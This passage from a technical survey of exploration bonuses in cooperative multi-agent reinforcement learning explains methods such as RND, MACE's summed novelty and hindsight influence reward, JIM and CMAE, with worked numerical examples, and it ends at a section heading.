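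In episodes of 50 steps, agents that maximised their own coverage specialised in the places they could reach without help. They later learned the task less well than agents that started from scratch. Agents with the joint aim collected many different combinations without spreading through the rooms. Agents with the pooled aim divided the space between them and learned the task fastest. These results are averages over only four runs.

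### Noise that never becomes familiar

Before RND, a common way to reward novelty was to use the agent's error in predicting its next observation. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, trained agents on this reward alone in 54 environments, and many of them made progress in games whose scores they never received. However, random outcomes stay unpredictable however often the agent sees them, so an agent in a maze can keep earning a high reward by watching a television that shows static. When the researchers gave the agent control of such a television, it learned to solve the maze much more slowly.

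The RND paper separates four causes of prediction error: too little data, randomness in the outcome, a model that lacks the necessary information or capacity, and training that fails to find the best fit. Only the first indicates novelty. RND avoids the second and third because its target is a fixed function of the current observation, which the predictor can represent.

This protects the agent from random outcomes but not from random observations, because each screen of static is a picture the predictor has never seen. In a maze where the agent could turn to a television at any time, *Beyond Surprise* (2023) found that RND gave its highest bonuses for watching it and that agents with RND did no better than agents without a bonus. In *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025), PPO with RND spent roughly two to four times as much of each episode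 in the room with the television as a method that pursues a goal. However, the success rate of PPO with RND fell by only about 11%, compared with 8% for the other method.

One remedy is to estimate how much of the prediction error learning cannot remove. In *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021), one action filled about half of the agent's observation with random numbers. This made agents rewarded for raw prediction error visit far fewer states, but agents that also estimated the noise explored almost as well as they did without the random numbers.

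### Teammates as a source of surprise

For an independent learner, a teammate can be a lasting source of prediction error, like the television. Suppose the robot that pushes at the lever-operated door predicts whether the door will open (1) or not (0). While its unseen partner pulls the lever 10% of the time, the best prediction is 0.1, which has an average squared error of 0.09 that more experience can't reduce. If the partner then learns to pull the lever 90% of the time, the error jumps to 0.73 and falls only as the robot's model adapts. At the jump, the robot's bonus is about eight times larger, even though the robot hasn't gone anywhere new.

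The count bonus in the grid puzzles avoids this because it excludes the doors, but an agent then earns nothing extra for seeing a door open for the first time. RND uses everything in the observation, including any visible teammates, whose movements can make a familiar place look new. This is sometimes useful because local novelty then captures part of the joint novelty. In the original version of Pass, where each agent sees the other's position, a count of full observations would already be a joint count.

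Böhmer, Rashid and Whiteson (2019), in *Exploration with Unreliable Intrinsic Reward in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, describe further difficulties. Partial observation makes visit counts less reliable. Any teammate may have caused a surprising outcome, so it's unclear whose action deserves the reward. A novelty estimate that depends on a network still being trained also goes out of date.

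They tested the consequences with four Q-learners that shared one network and hunted prey on a grid 41 cells high and 10 wide. Prey at the bottom was worth 5 and prey at the top 10, but half of all upward moves failed. A bonus equal to the largest uncertainty estimate among the four agents made them learn faster but then kept them from settling on the best policy. They got better results by giving the bonus only to a central agent, which controlled half of the training episodes and which they discarded afterwards. The four hunters learned from the same data using only the real reward, and in tests they found the better prey without the earlier instability. Independent learners have no central agent to receive the bonus. In *Wonder Wins Ways* (2025), each agent instead calibrates its curiosity by modelling its teammates' intentions.

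### Newer measures of one agent's novelty

Several recent methods change how an agent measures the novelty of its own observations. For example, *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) addresses inconsistencies in the RND bonus by drawing the target's output from a normal distribution instead of fixing it. This also allows a mathematical analysis of how the bonus shrinks.

Other methods measure distance instead of counting visits. The local bonus in the rover experiments is $\log(d_k + 1)$, where $d_k$ is the distance from the current observation to its $k$-th nearest neighbour among the agent's observations in the same episode. In *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph-Form Guided Exploration* (2026), each agent trains its own network to estimate temporal distance, a measure of how hard it is to get from one state to another. The bonus is the smallest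 temporal distance between the current state and any earlier one in the episode. Two cells on opposite sides of a wall are close on the map but can be far apart in time, so reaching the other side earns a large bonus. The researchers warn that exploring this way can disrupt coordination the team has already learned, so they constrain the exploration.

*Contextual Knowledge Sharing in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Decentralized Communication and Coordination* (Du, Thudumu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the visit count with the time since the agent last saw a place. Places it has already seen can then become novel again, which suits the paper's environments because obstacles appear during an episode. The agents have individual goals and exchange observations with others they meet, so only the novelty measure is relevant to independent learners.

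None of these measures solves the problem of the agent on the switch. An agent that stands still is at distance zero from its previous state, so the temporal-distance bonus is zero from the second step on, and the nearest-neighbour bonus falls to zero within a few steps. A lifelong count would still give a small bonus at each step, so an agent that uses an episodic measure has even less reason to hold the door open while its partner explores.

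## Sharing a novelty signal between agents

An agent that measures only the novelty of its own observations gains almost nothing by holding a door open for a partner. In MACE (2024), Jiang and colleagues give it a reason to do so by having agents tell one another during training how novel their observations are. Later studies have taken MACE as their starting point. One of them, the anonymous workshop study *When Intrinsic Motivation Fails* (2025), describes MACE as the first intrinsic-reward method made specifically for decentralised agents.

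MACE also rewards an agent for influencing its teammates' exploration, but the shared novelty reward works without this second part.

### How the sum works

At every training step, each agent does the following:

1. It takes an action, receives its next observation and computes the local novelty $u^i_t$ of that observation.
2. It sends this number to every teammate and receives theirs.
3. It adds up all the numbers, including its own, and uses the total as its intrinsic reward:

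$$r^i_{\text{nov}} = \sum_j u^j_t.$$

The agents train with IPPO on the team's reward plus this total. Every agent adds up the same numbers, so they all earn the same intrinsic reward. Jiang and colleagues present the sum as a heuristic that approximates the novelty of the team's joint situation. The table below compares the sum with a joint count, using the count bonus of $10/\sqrt{n}$, and also shows the maximum, an alternative they tested.

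| Case | Own bonuses | Sum | Maximum | Joint count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: agent 1 is on a familiar switch, agent 2 is in a new cell | 0.1 and 10 | 10.1 | 10 | 10 |
| B: both are in cells they know well, but never at the same time before | 1 and 1 | 2 | 1 | 10 |
| C: each is in a cell that is new to it but that the other has searched | 10 and 10 | 20 | 10 | 10 |

In case A, summing the agents' novelty bonuses gives agent 1 an incentive to hold the switch. If agent 2 walks through 20 new cells, agent 1 earns about 202 while it stands on the switch, compared with 2 from its own bonus. The switch matters only until agent 2 has crossed. After that, agent 2 can search the right-hand room with the door closed, so agent 1 would earn the same 10 per step wherever it stood. In Pass, holding the switch until agent 2 has crossed is enough, and the same incentive works in reverse when agent 2 holds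 the second switch and agent 1 walks into cells it has never visited.

In case B, the sum misses most of the novelty. It can also rank a less novel situation above a more novel one. Suppose the two agents have walked down a corridor side by side ten times. Each has a count of 10 for its cell, so the sum is 6.3, three times as much as in case B. A joint count would give only 3.2, because the team has already been in this combination ten times.

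Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that agents with so little information can't close the gap entirely. The gap does limited harm in Pass, because each combination the team needs immediately leads to an individual discovery, when an agent walks through the door into new cells. The test by Toquebiau and colleagues, in which four agents move along a line of 40 positions, offers no such discoveries. If the agents spread 40,000 steps evenly over the line, each visits every position 1,000 times, and the sum falls from 40 to about 1.3. By then the team has tried at most 1.6% of the 2.6 million combinations of positions.

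In case C, each agent earns twice as much for searching places the team already knows as it would with a joint count, so the sum doesn't discourage redundant search.

### Sum against maximum

Jiang and colleagues compared the sum and the maximum of the agents' numbers on Pass, without the influence reward, and the agents learned better with the sum. Judging by the three cases, the maximum looks like the better choice, since it equals the joint count in A and C. They ran the comparison only on this puzzle and don't explain the result.

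A plausible explanation is that, with the maximum, an agent's own search doesn't raise its reward when a teammate has found something at least as new. While agent 2 walks through new cells, agent 1 earns 10 per step whether it searches or revisits familiar cells. With the sum, each new cell agent 1 finds earns it another 10, so both agents still have a reason to search.

### A channel between every pair

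Jiang and colleagues' method requires a connection between every pair of agents, so two agents send two messages per step and eight send 56. They list this as a limitation and leave thinning out the network to future work.

The agents' novelty bonuses must also be comparable. In Overcooked and StarCraft, each agent's RND bonus depends on its own random target network, and Jiang and colleagues did not normalise it. An agent whose predictor happens to make larger errors would therefore contribute more to every agent's reward. An agent that has found a lasting source of noise, such as a television showing static, would also add that noise to its teammates' rewards.

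### Credit for discoveries an agent did not cause

When the agents' novelty rewards are summed, each agent receives a reward for every discovery its teammates make, including those it did nothing to cause. If agent 1 walks into a corner while agent 2 finds a new room, the learning algorithm treats walking into the corner as a success.

These errors cancel out on average, because if agent 2 would have found the room anyway, the discovery adds equally to the return of each of agent 1's actions. But they make agent 1's return noisier. Suppose agent 2's luck makes that return vary by a standard deviation of 100, while the better of two actions is worth 5 more. Agent 1 must try each action about 800 times before the difference between their averages is as large as its standard error. With eight such teammates acting independently, it needs about 6,400 tries of each.

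Jiang and colleagues mapped the rewards that agent 1 received in the left room of Pass, averaged over updates 700 to 1,000. The summed reward was higher at the bottom of the room, where the switch is, than at the top. However, it was high across a broad area, whereas the influence reward peaked around the switch. They also tried replacing the influence reward with the teammates' accumulated future novelty, which an agent earned whether or not its own actions had contributed. These agents did worse than full MACE on all three grid puzzles, so rewarding teammates' discoveries more heavily does not replace identifying which agents made them possible.

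Chen, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *MIR*, also argue that shared novelty measures make it hard to reward agents individually. They give each agent its own novelty bonus plus a second reward based on the most novel observation among its teammates. To keep agents from neglecting their own search, they multiply this second reward by a weight that rises with the agent's own novelty relative to the team's:

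$$w_k = \frac{e^{u_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{u_j/T}},$$

where $T$ is a temperature that controls how sharply the weights differ.

This weighting can withhold the reward from the agent that needs it most. With case A's numbers and $T = 1$, the agent on the switch has a weight of about 0.00005, so it receives almost nothing for its partner's discovery. With a much higher temperature, both weights approach one half, and it receives nearly 5. The outcome depends on the temperature and on how the designer scales the bonuses.

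Chen and colleagues report good results on small mazes in which one agent must open a door for another. The agents are rewarded only when all of them reach the goal, with a maximum reward of 2. On a 6 by 6 map with a key and a door, the second reward raised one novelty method's score from 1.32 to 1.97 and another's from 1.61 to 1.75. They trained with MAPPO, so a central value function helped assign credit.

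### Bonuses that fade

A lifelong bonus, which is based on visit counts over all of training, shrinks every time an agent returns to a place. Designers want the bonus to fade eventually so that the agents concentrate on the task. But if it runs out before the agents have earned any task reward, they have no reward left to learn from.

*When Intrinsic Motivation Fails* describes how this happens in tasks with several coordination checkpoints. A checkpoint is a joint position, such as two agents on two pressure plates, and the team must reach all the checkpoints in order within one episode to earn the reward. While the agents search for the second checkpoint, they have to pass the first one again in each episode, and each pass lowers the bonus there. Eventually they have little incentive to pass it, and they lose access to the area where the second checkpoint lies. The paper calls this coordination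 de-synchronisation.

A count-based bonus can fade quickly. After 10,000 crossings, an agent's bonus for the cell just behind the first door has fallen from 10 to 0.1. A team that crosses once per episode in 128 parallel copies of the environment reaches that count in 78 updates. Summing the agents' bonuses doesn't prevent this, because the agent on the switch depends on its partner's bonus, which also fades.

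The researchers expect the problem to grow with two properties of a task. One is $L$, the number of checkpoints. The other is geometric pressure, $\beta$, a number between 0 and 1 that is higher when the layout forces agents to go back over ground they have already covered. They built two-agent grid maps that vary both:

| Map | Checkpoints | Forced backtracking | Lifelong bonus alone |
|---|---|---|---|
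| Maze | 1 | None needed | About as good as the other bonuses |
| Pass | 2 | Low | Slightly worse than the combined bonus |
| Pass2 | 2 | Higher | Much worse |
| Pass3 | 2 | High ($\beta \approx 1$) | Much worse |

In Pass3, one agent must return across the starting area to reach the second door. The researchers also included SecretRoom, which has two checkpoints, and DoubleRoom, which extends Pass3 to more than two checkpoints.

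They compared the lifelong bonus with an episodic one, which rewards only the first visit to a cell in each episode, and with the product of the two:

$$u^i = \frac{1}{\sqrt{N_k(s^i)}} \cdot \mathbb{1}\left[N_e(s^i) = 1\right].$$

Here $N_k$ counts the agent's visits to a cell over all $k$ episodes so far, $N_e$ counts its visits in the current episode, and the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 on the first visit and 0 afterwards. The combined bonus kept performing well on the maps where performance with the lifelong bonus deteriorated.

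These results are preliminary. The researchers give no scores or number of runs, and their theoretical analysis was still under way. Their hypothesis concerns agents that don't communicate, but in all their experiments the agents shared novelty, through either the plain sum or full MACE. Their formula for the lifelong bonus is $\sqrt{N_k}$, without the inverse that appears in the combined formula. As written, it would reward agents for returning to familiar places, so it is probably a misprint. Their claim that the combination is a complete solution goes well beyond this evidence.

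The combined bonus contains the same fading factor as the lifelong one, so it can't remove the fading. A more likely benefit is that it stops rewarding agents for lingering. In a region where every cell has a count of 10,000, an agent with the lifelong bonus collects 0.01 at every step, even if it moves back and forth between two cells. With the combined bonus, it collects 0.01 for each cell only once per episode, so it has to move on to collect more. This favours long routes through old checkpoints and beyond.

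The fading factor is also useful because a purely episodic bonus doesn't shrink over training. If each first visit in an episode gives a bonus of 1 and two agents share the sum, exploring Pass for 200 more steps is worth about 173 in discounted reward, more than the 100 for finishing. Once each cell has a count of 10,000, the combined bonus reduces this to 1.7, so finishing is clearly better.

Toquebiau and colleagues found that the episodic and lifelong factors were both necessary in their method, which rewards joint novelty. In a task where two agents had to find the best pair of landmarks, removing either factor made performance significantly worse over 11 runs. Without the lifelong factor, the agents lacked an incentive to look for unseen configurations, and without the episodic factor they explored less efficiently.

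An episodic bonus also places demands on an agent's memory, because the agent receives the bonus on its first visit to a cell but not on its second. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen, 2026) tested single agents that had to discover an invisible path, where each wrong step sent them back to the start. An episodic bonus raised the success rate of one network with strong memory from 17% to 63%. With a GRU, the type of recurrent network that Jiang and colleagues used in MACE, the success rate rose only from 14% to 18%, and with a network without memory it fell from 6% to almost zero.

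When the environment rewarded progress along the path, the same bonus lowered the success rate of four of the five networks with memory. Malegaonkar and colleagues note that such bonuses lack the mathematical form that guarantees the optimal policy stays the same. Their experiments had no teammates, so they show only that the choice of network could affect how well an episodic bonus works in a team.

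### Rewards based on how teammates see a place

In Iqbal and Sha's method, agent 1 learns how novel its own location is to agent 2, whereas in MACE it learns how novel agent 2's location is to agent 2. They propose that any reward built from this information should never rise because a place has become more familiar to some agent, and should approach zero when the place is no longer new to the agent receiving the reward.

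Iqbal and Sha adopted the second property to keep agents from repeatedly exploring the same areas at the "persuasion" of others. The summed reward violates it, since agent 1 earns 10.1 on a switch it has visited 10,000 times. But in Pass, an agent has to stay in a familiar place to help its partner, and a reward with this property would not keep it there. Iqbal and Sha's method targets the redundant search in case C.

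They define four such rewards:

- **Minimum:** the agent earns the lowest novelty that any agent assigns to its location. If agent 1 enters a cell that agent 2 has visited 100 times, it earns 1 instead of 10.
- **Covering:** the agent earns a reward only in places that are more novel to it than to the average agent, so agents keep shifting around.
- **Burrowing:** the agent earns a reward only in places that are less novel to it than to the average agent, so it keeps going deeper into its own region until it reaches a dead end.
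- **Leader-follower:** one agent burrows and the others cover the ground it has opened up.

Because nobody knows in advance which reward suits a task, the method trains a set of policies for each reward at the same time, plus a set for the ordinary independent bonus. At the start of each episode, a learned selector chooses which set the team will use. The table shows how many of two treasures a pair of agents found on a grid, averaged over six runs.

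| Reward | All treasures, split between agents | Same treasure for both | One assigned treasure each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.14 | 2.00 | 1.39 |
| Minimum | 1.62 | 0.92 | 0.67 |
| Covering | 0.13 | 1.11 | 0.29 |
| Burrowing | 1.98 | 0.98 | 0.67 |
| Leader-follower | 0.18 | 1.73 | 0.83 |
| Learned selector | 2.00 | 1.83 | 2.00 |

The best fixed reward depends on the task. Burrowing was by far the best when the agents had to spread out, and the independent bonus did best when both agents had to reach the same treasure. The selector was usually close to the best, but it has to use some episodes to try every option. When three agents had to collect the same treasure, the selector averaged 1.80 out of 3, while leader-follower found all three in every run.

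The minimum reward can also leave a team stuck if one agent is the first to explore every region that contains a reward, because the others don't know about the reward and have no incentive to go there. This risk would be more serious for independent learners, because no agent learns from another's experience.

Iqbal and Sha also found that their method led to more efficient learning than a count of the team's joint positions did. They suggest that a joint count leads agents to search thoroughly but doesn't encourage them to divide the space. Rewarding agents for how well their pooled positions cover the space doesn't guarantee that they divide it either. According to *Towards Principled Unsupervised Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), agents can satisfy this objective either by forming groups that cover different parts of the space or by each covering all of it evenly.

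Hernandez, Fernández and colleagues (2025), in *Extending NGU to Multi-Agent RL*, tested a simpler rule for reducing redundant search. NGU (Never Give Up) is a single-agent method that rewards episodic novelty. In their version, an observation stops being novel for all agents once $k$ different agents have visited it. They ran 15 trials of each variant in a chase game in which all pursuers earn a reward when any of them catches the target.

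With $k = 1$, sharing novelty gave results comparable to those of agents with separate memories. When the agents also shared a store of experience, sharing novelty sped up learning at first, but agents that did not share novelty later overtook those that did. Larger values of $k$ made performance worse, possibly because, with $k = 2$, an agent can keep earning a bonus for the same place until a second agent goes there.

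This result is weak evidence about tasks like Pass, because a single pursuer can make the catch in the pursuit task. The rule also requires the agents to compare what they have seen, so they must share more than one number per step.

### Rewards for joint novelty

Joint intrinsic motivation (JIM), a method from Toquebiau and colleagues, would solve case B directly. It uses one novelty module for the team and gives every agent the same bonus.

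The test used two agents and two sets of three coloured landmarks. The team earned 10 per step if both agents stood on red landmarks, 2 if both stood on blue and 1 if both stood on yellow. A single agent on blue or yellow earned the team 0.5, so each agent could learn by itself that blue and yellow earned a reward. The agents saw only what was within 60 centimetres, and often couldn't tell where the other had gone.

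Without a bonus, the agents settled on blue or yellow. With a bonus for local novelty, they found the red landmarks in 2 of 11 runs, but many other runs ended with only one agent on a landmark. With JIM's joint bonus, the agents found the red landmarks in more than half of the runs and settled on blue in the rest. Training with local bonuses also took about 24% longer than with JIM, because each agent needed its own novelty module.

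JIM gives all agents the same bonus regardless of which agent made the situation new, so it does not solve the credit problem. Toquebiau and colleagues rely on QMIX, which combines the agents' value estimates during training, to work out how much each agent contributed.

Aydeniz and colleagues, in their rover experiments, instead reward each agent for its own part in the joint novelty. They replace agent $i$'s observation with the one it had a step earlier and compare how likely the two are, given what its teammates observe:

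$$\log p(o^i_t \mid o^{-i}_t) - \log p(o^i_{t-1} \mid o^{-i}_t).$$

They then convert this difference into a positive reward. Aydeniz and colleagues estimate the likelihoods by counting similar situations in the team's memory of the episode, because the number of joint observations grows too quickly to estimate them directly.

However, this measure wouldn't help an agent that holds a switch. In the MACE version of Pass, such an agent observes its own coordinates and the open door, and neither changes from one step to the next. The difference is therefore zero whatever its partner discovers, and the agent receives the same amount at every step.

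### Shared goals

Liu and colleagues take a different approach in cooperative multi-agent exploration, or CMAE. Instead of rewarding novelty wherever it occurs, the method chooses one rarely visited state and trains all the agents to reach it together:

1. It considers a few features of the full state at a time, such as one agent's horizontal position or whether the door is open. Each selection of features is a restricted space, and the method counts how often the team has seen each of its values.
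2. It picks a restricted space at random, favouring those that the team has covered unevenly.
3. From a sample of states the team has already visited, it takes the one with the lowest count in that space as the common goal.
4. It trains a separate set of exploration policies, which earn a bonus when the team reaches the goal. Another set, the target policies, learns only from the task reward.
5. The agents act with a mixture of the two, and the share of the exploration policies falls to zero during training.

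This suits Pass well, because the door is a single feature with two values. If it is open in only 1% of the steps, that space scores 0.08 for evenness, where 1 is perfectly even. The method is about two and a half times as likely to choose this space as one that the team has covered evenly, so states with an open door become common goals. Goals come only from past experience, so the agents must first have opened the door by chance at least once.

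On Pass, Secret-Room and a puzzle in which two agents push a heavy box, CMAE's agents succeeded every time within 3 million steps. Q-learners with a count bonus never earned a reward in that time, even though Liu and colleagues let them share their visit counts. Their failure is not direct evidence against sharing novelty, because 3 million steps correspond to only 78 updates in the grid experiments of Jiang and colleagues. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that CMAE needs less experience than MACE on Pass and Secret-Room, and attribute this to CMAE's access to the full state, its use of tables and its ability to learn from old data.

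In StarCraft battles that rewarded the agents only for the outcome, CMAE won 48% of the time with three soldiers on each side and 44% with two soldiers against one stronger enemy. QMIX with a count bonus won 12% and 20% of the time, respectively. CMAE's results varied widely, with a standard deviation of 35 percentage points over five runs in the first battle. In that battle, removing the restricted spaces cut its win rate to 9%, and using one set of policies for both exploration and the task cut it to 25%. No method won a harder battle in which the agents had to scatter five enemies and fight them one at a time.

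The set of restricted spaces becomes harder to search as the state gains features. Pass has five features, which give 25 restricted spaces of up to three features. If each of the six units in the smallest StarCraft battle contributes five features, there are 4,525 such spaces. Amato raises concerns about scalability and adds that the method requires domain knowledge to build and extend its set of spaces. Liu and colleagues say they use no domain knowledge to select a space, but the method needs a state description whose individual features are meaningful, such as an entry for the door.

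### What the agents must exchange

In none of these methods do the agents exchange anything when acting, apart from what they can observe. Their requirements during training differ a great deal:

| Method | Needed for the exploration reward | Needed for the rest of training |
|---|---|---|
| Summed novelty (Jiang and colleagues) | One number from each teammate | Nothing |
| Mutual reward (Chen and colleagues) | One or two numbers from each teammate | Central value function |
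| Others' view of a place (Iqbal and Sha) | Each teammate's novelty for the agent's own observation | Full state, all actions, partly shared value networks |
| Joint novelty (Toquebiau and colleagues) | All observations | Combined value function |
| Individual contribution (Aydeniz and colleagues) | All observations | Central value function |
| Shared goals (Liu and colleagues) | Full state | All observations and actions |

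Independent learners could use Chen and colleagues' reward with little more communication than MACE requires, though nobody has shown that it works without a central value function. Iqbal and Sha's rewards would require each agent to send its observation to every teammate and receive a novelty value in return, and all agents would need the same kind of observation. Robots with different sensors could not do this, but they could exchange novelty values if they agreed on a common scale. Joint novelty and shared goals need a common record of what the whole team has observed, which agents with different owners may not have.

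## Rewarding an agent for its effect on teammates' exploration

With summed novelty, an agent earns a reward for every discovery a teammate makes, whether or not the agent helped. The second half of MACE adds a reward for the effect of the agent's own action on its teammates' exploration. If an agent steps on a switch and its partner then reaches places it could not otherwise have reached, the agent on the switch earns an extra reward for that step.

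### A teammate's accumulated novelty

A step onto a switch rarely produces a discovery at the same moment, because the partner still has to walk to the door. Jiang and colleagues therefore count everything that teammate $j$ finds from step $t$ until the end of the episode, with later finds discounted:

$$z^j_t = \sum_{t' \ge t} \gamma^{t'-t}\, u^j_{t'},$$

where $u^j$ is the teammate's local novelty. A partner that walks through 50 unvisited cells, each worth 10, has a $z$ of about 395. A partner shut in the left half for 200 steps, where each cell is worth only 0.1, has a $z$ of about 9. Agent $i$ can calculate $z^j$ itself, because it has already received every number in the sum.

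### Weighted mutual information

The agent's action matters if $z$ tends to differ depending on which action it took. Mutual information measures this dependence:

$$I(A;Z \mid o) = \sum_{a,z} p(a,z \mid o)\, \log \frac{p(a,z \mid o)}{p(a \mid o)\,p(z \mid o)}.$$

Here $a$ is agent $i$'s action, $o$ its observation and $z$ the teammate's accumulated novelty. The measure is zero when the action does not help predict $z$, and it grows as the action predicts $z$ better. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat.

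Mutual information ignores whether $z$ is large or small. Jiang and colleagues illustrate this with two invented states in which an agent has two actions and its teammate's $z$ can be 1, 5 or 9:

| State and action | $z=1$ | $z=5$ | $z=9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1, action $a_1$ | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| State 1, action $a_2$ | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| State 2, action $a_1$ | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| State 2, action $a_2$ | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

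Suppose the agent chooses both actions equally often. In state 1, $z=5$ then occurs 45% of the time. The pair $(a_1, 5)$ has probability 0.4 and contributes $0.4 \log(0.8/0.45) = 0.230$ nats to the mutual information. The pair $(a_1, 1)$ has probability 0.05 and contributes $0.05 \log(0.1/0.45) = -0.075$ nats. The value 9 is equally likely after both actions, so it contributes nothing. Action $a_1$ adds 0.155 nats and, by symmetry, so does $a_2$, for a total of 0.31 nats. In state 2, the same probabilities apply to 5 and 9 instead of 1 and 5, so the mutual information is also 0.31 nats.

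However, state 2 matters more for exploration. Choosing $a_2$ there raises the teammate's average novelty from 5.0 to 7.8, whereas choosing $a_2$ in state 1 lowers it from 5.0 to 2.2. Jiang and colleagues therefore multiply each term by $z$:

$$\omega I(A;Z \mid o) = \sum_{a,z} p(a,z \mid o)\; z\, \log \frac{p(a,z \mid o)}{p(a \mid o)\,p(z \mid o)}.$$

The weighted measure counts each of the two values of $z$ that depend on the action in proportion to its size, which gives $0.155 \times (1+5) = 0.93$ in state 1 and $0.155 \times (5+9) = 2.17$ in state 2.

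The weight also gives the agent a reason to prefer $a_1$ in state 1. Without it, both actions earn 0.31 on average, so the agent is rewarded as much for shutting a door on a teammate as for opening it. With it, $a_1$ earns 2.15 and $a_2$ loses 0.29.

### The reward in hindsight

The weighted measure describes an observation, but a learning algorithm needs a reward for each step. The measure is an average over the pairs $(a,z)$ that occur under the agents' current policies. The agent can therefore receive the term inside the average at each step, and its rewards will average out to the measure. Two substitutions make the term computable. The probability $p(a \mid o)$ is the agent's own policy $\pi^i(a \mid o)$, and by Bayes' rule $p(a,z \mid o)/p(z \mid o) = p(a \mid o,z)$. This gives

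$$r^{i \to j}_{\text{hin}} = z^j \log \frac{p(a^i \mid o^i, z^j)}{\pi^i(a^i \mid o^i)}.$$

The numerator is the posterior probability that the agent took this action, given how much its teammate later found. If the agent takes the action more often before large discoveries than it does in general, the ratio exceeds 1 and the reward is positive. If the teammate would have made the discovery anyway, the ratio is 1 and the reward is zero, however large $z$ is. Jiang and colleagues call this a hindsight reward because $z$ is unknown until the episode ends.

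In state 2 of the example, an agent that plays $a_2$ and sees $z=9$ earns $9 \log(0.889/0.5) = 5.2$. If it plays $a_1$ and its teammate still finds 9, it earns −13.5, because that discovery usually follows $a_2$. On average, $a_2$ earns 3.4 and $a_1$ earns 0.95.

Pass works the same way. Suppose an agent next to the switch chooses each of its four moves 25% of the time, but steps onto the switch in 70% of the cases where its partner's $z$ turns out to be about 400. The agent's reward for that step is $400 \log(0.7/0.25)$, or about 410, before the designer scales it down.

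### Estimating the posterior from recent data

The agent knows its own policy, but it has to estimate the posterior from experience. In the grid puzzles it counts:

$$\hat p(a \mid o, z) = \frac{n(a,o,z)}{n(o,z)}.$$

This requires sorting $z$ into a limited number of bins. Novelty keeps falling as the agents explore, so with fixed bins every value would eventually land in the lowest one. After each round of data collection, the agent therefore ranks the teammate's novelty values, splits them into fifths and relabels them 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. It then sorts the discounted sums of these labels, which stay on a stable scale, into 30 bins.

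Overcooked and StarCraft have too many observations to count, so a small neural network with two hidden layers of 64 units learns to predict the agent's action from the observation and $z$.

The data must be recent because the posterior depends on the policies that produced them. Suppose moving up in a certain cell has no effect on an agent's teammate, and the agent used to move up there a quarter of the time but now does so half the time. Old data still give a posterior of 0.25, so the log ratio is $\log(0.25/0.5) = -0.69$ and the agent loses $0.69z$ whenever it moves up. The teammates' policies also change, which alters how much novelty follows each action.

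In theory, the agent should estimate the posterior using only data from its current policy. Pass has 1,800 possible observations per agent and 30 bins for $z$, or 54,000 combinations, but a round of data collection has only 38,400 steps. When a combination occurs once, the estimated posterior is 1 for whichever action the agent took. Under a uniform policy with four moves, the log ratio is then $\log 4 = 1.39$, as large as if the action had fully determined the teammate's discoveries.

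Jiang and colleagues compared data windows of 1, 10 and 50 rounds, and 10 did best on all three grid puzzles. A window of 1 did worse than 10 on SecretRoom and the three-agent puzzle MultiRoom, and a window of 50 did worse than 10 on Pass and SecretRoom. The researchers attribute this to a trade-off between noise and bias. The puzzle sizes fit this explanation, because MultiRoom has 16 times as many observations as Pass, so it needs more data and gains more from keeping old samples.

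### The whole algorithm

MACE combines both rewards. Each agent has its own networks and repeats the following steps:

1. It acts by its own policy, receives the team reward and its next observation, and calculates the local novelty of that observation.
2. It sends this one number to every teammate, receives theirs, and stores them with its own observation and action.
3. When the episode ends, it calculates each teammate's $z$ at every step. This needs no further messages.
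4. It updates its estimate of the posterior for each teammate.
5. It calculates the shaped reward for every step:

$$r^i = r^{\text{ext}} + \sum_j u^j + \lambda \sum_{j \ne i} z^j \log \frac{p(a^i \mid o^i, z^j)}{\pi^i(a^i \mid o^i)}.$$

6. It updates its policy and value function with IPPO.

The agents share no parameters and exchange no information when acting. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much influence counts relative to novelty. Because the hindsight reward requires samples from the current policies, Jiang and colleagues built MACE on IPPO and left a Q-learning version to future work.

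Each agent keeps one table or network per teammate to estimate a posterior, so a team of eight needs 56. A simpler version adds up the teammates' novelty and estimates a single posterior per agent. On MultiRoom it learned about as well as full MACE. The separate estimates did better than the combined one when agents used only their own novelty alongside the hindsight reward. Jiang and colleagues used the simpler version for the StarCraft battle with eight soldiers on each side.

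### What each part contributes

Jiang and colleagues tested the two factors of the hindsight reward separately on the three grid puzzles, with five runs on Pass and eight on each of the other two. Agents that received only the log ratio, which averages to plain mutual information, and agents that received only $z$ both did worse than full MACE on all three puzzles.

Another ablation removed the summed novelty but kept the hindsight reward, so each agent was rewarded for its own novelty and for its influence on teammates' exploration. On the grid puzzles, these agents did better than agents rewarded only for their own novelty. In Overcooked, however, they did worse than agents with summed novelty and no hindsight reward. The gap was largest when agents could pass items only across the middle of the counter.

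Performance depends heavily on $\lambda$. On all three grid puzzles, 0.01 clearly outperformed 0.1 and 0.001. The researchers used 0.1 for Overcooked, but their StarCraft values varied 200-fold, from 0.005 for three soldiers against three to 0.1 for eight against eight and 1.0 for two soldiers against one stronger enemy. They explain that the two-soldier battle requires close coordination, whereas in the other battles a soldier can fire without depending on what its teammates do. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph-Form Guided Exploration* similarly describes rewards added for influence and information as often brittle to tune.

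The two-state example suggests one reason why a large $\lambda$ can hurt. Suppose that in state 2 the agent has learned to play $a_2$ 99% of the time. The outcome $z=5$ is now far more likely after $a_1$ (0.8) than overall (0.107), so the rare action $a_1$ earns a hindsight reward of 6.2 on average, while $a_2$ earns only 0.03. This reward pushes the agent back towards the worse action, and with no other reward the agent would settle at playing $a_1$ about one time in three. Summed novelty pushes the other way, because $a_2$ brings 2.8 more novelty on average. The push towards $a_1$ is only 0.06 at $\lambda = 0.01$, but at $\lambda = 1$ it exceeds the 2.8 from novelty. This can't be the whole explanation, since the researchers chose $\lambda = 1$ for the two-soldier battle.

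Once an agent always takes the same action, the posterior and policy probabilities of that action are both 1, so the hindsight reward is zero. The reward therefore helps the agent find out which choices matter, then fades as its policy becomes deterministic.

### Influence on a teammate's next state or return

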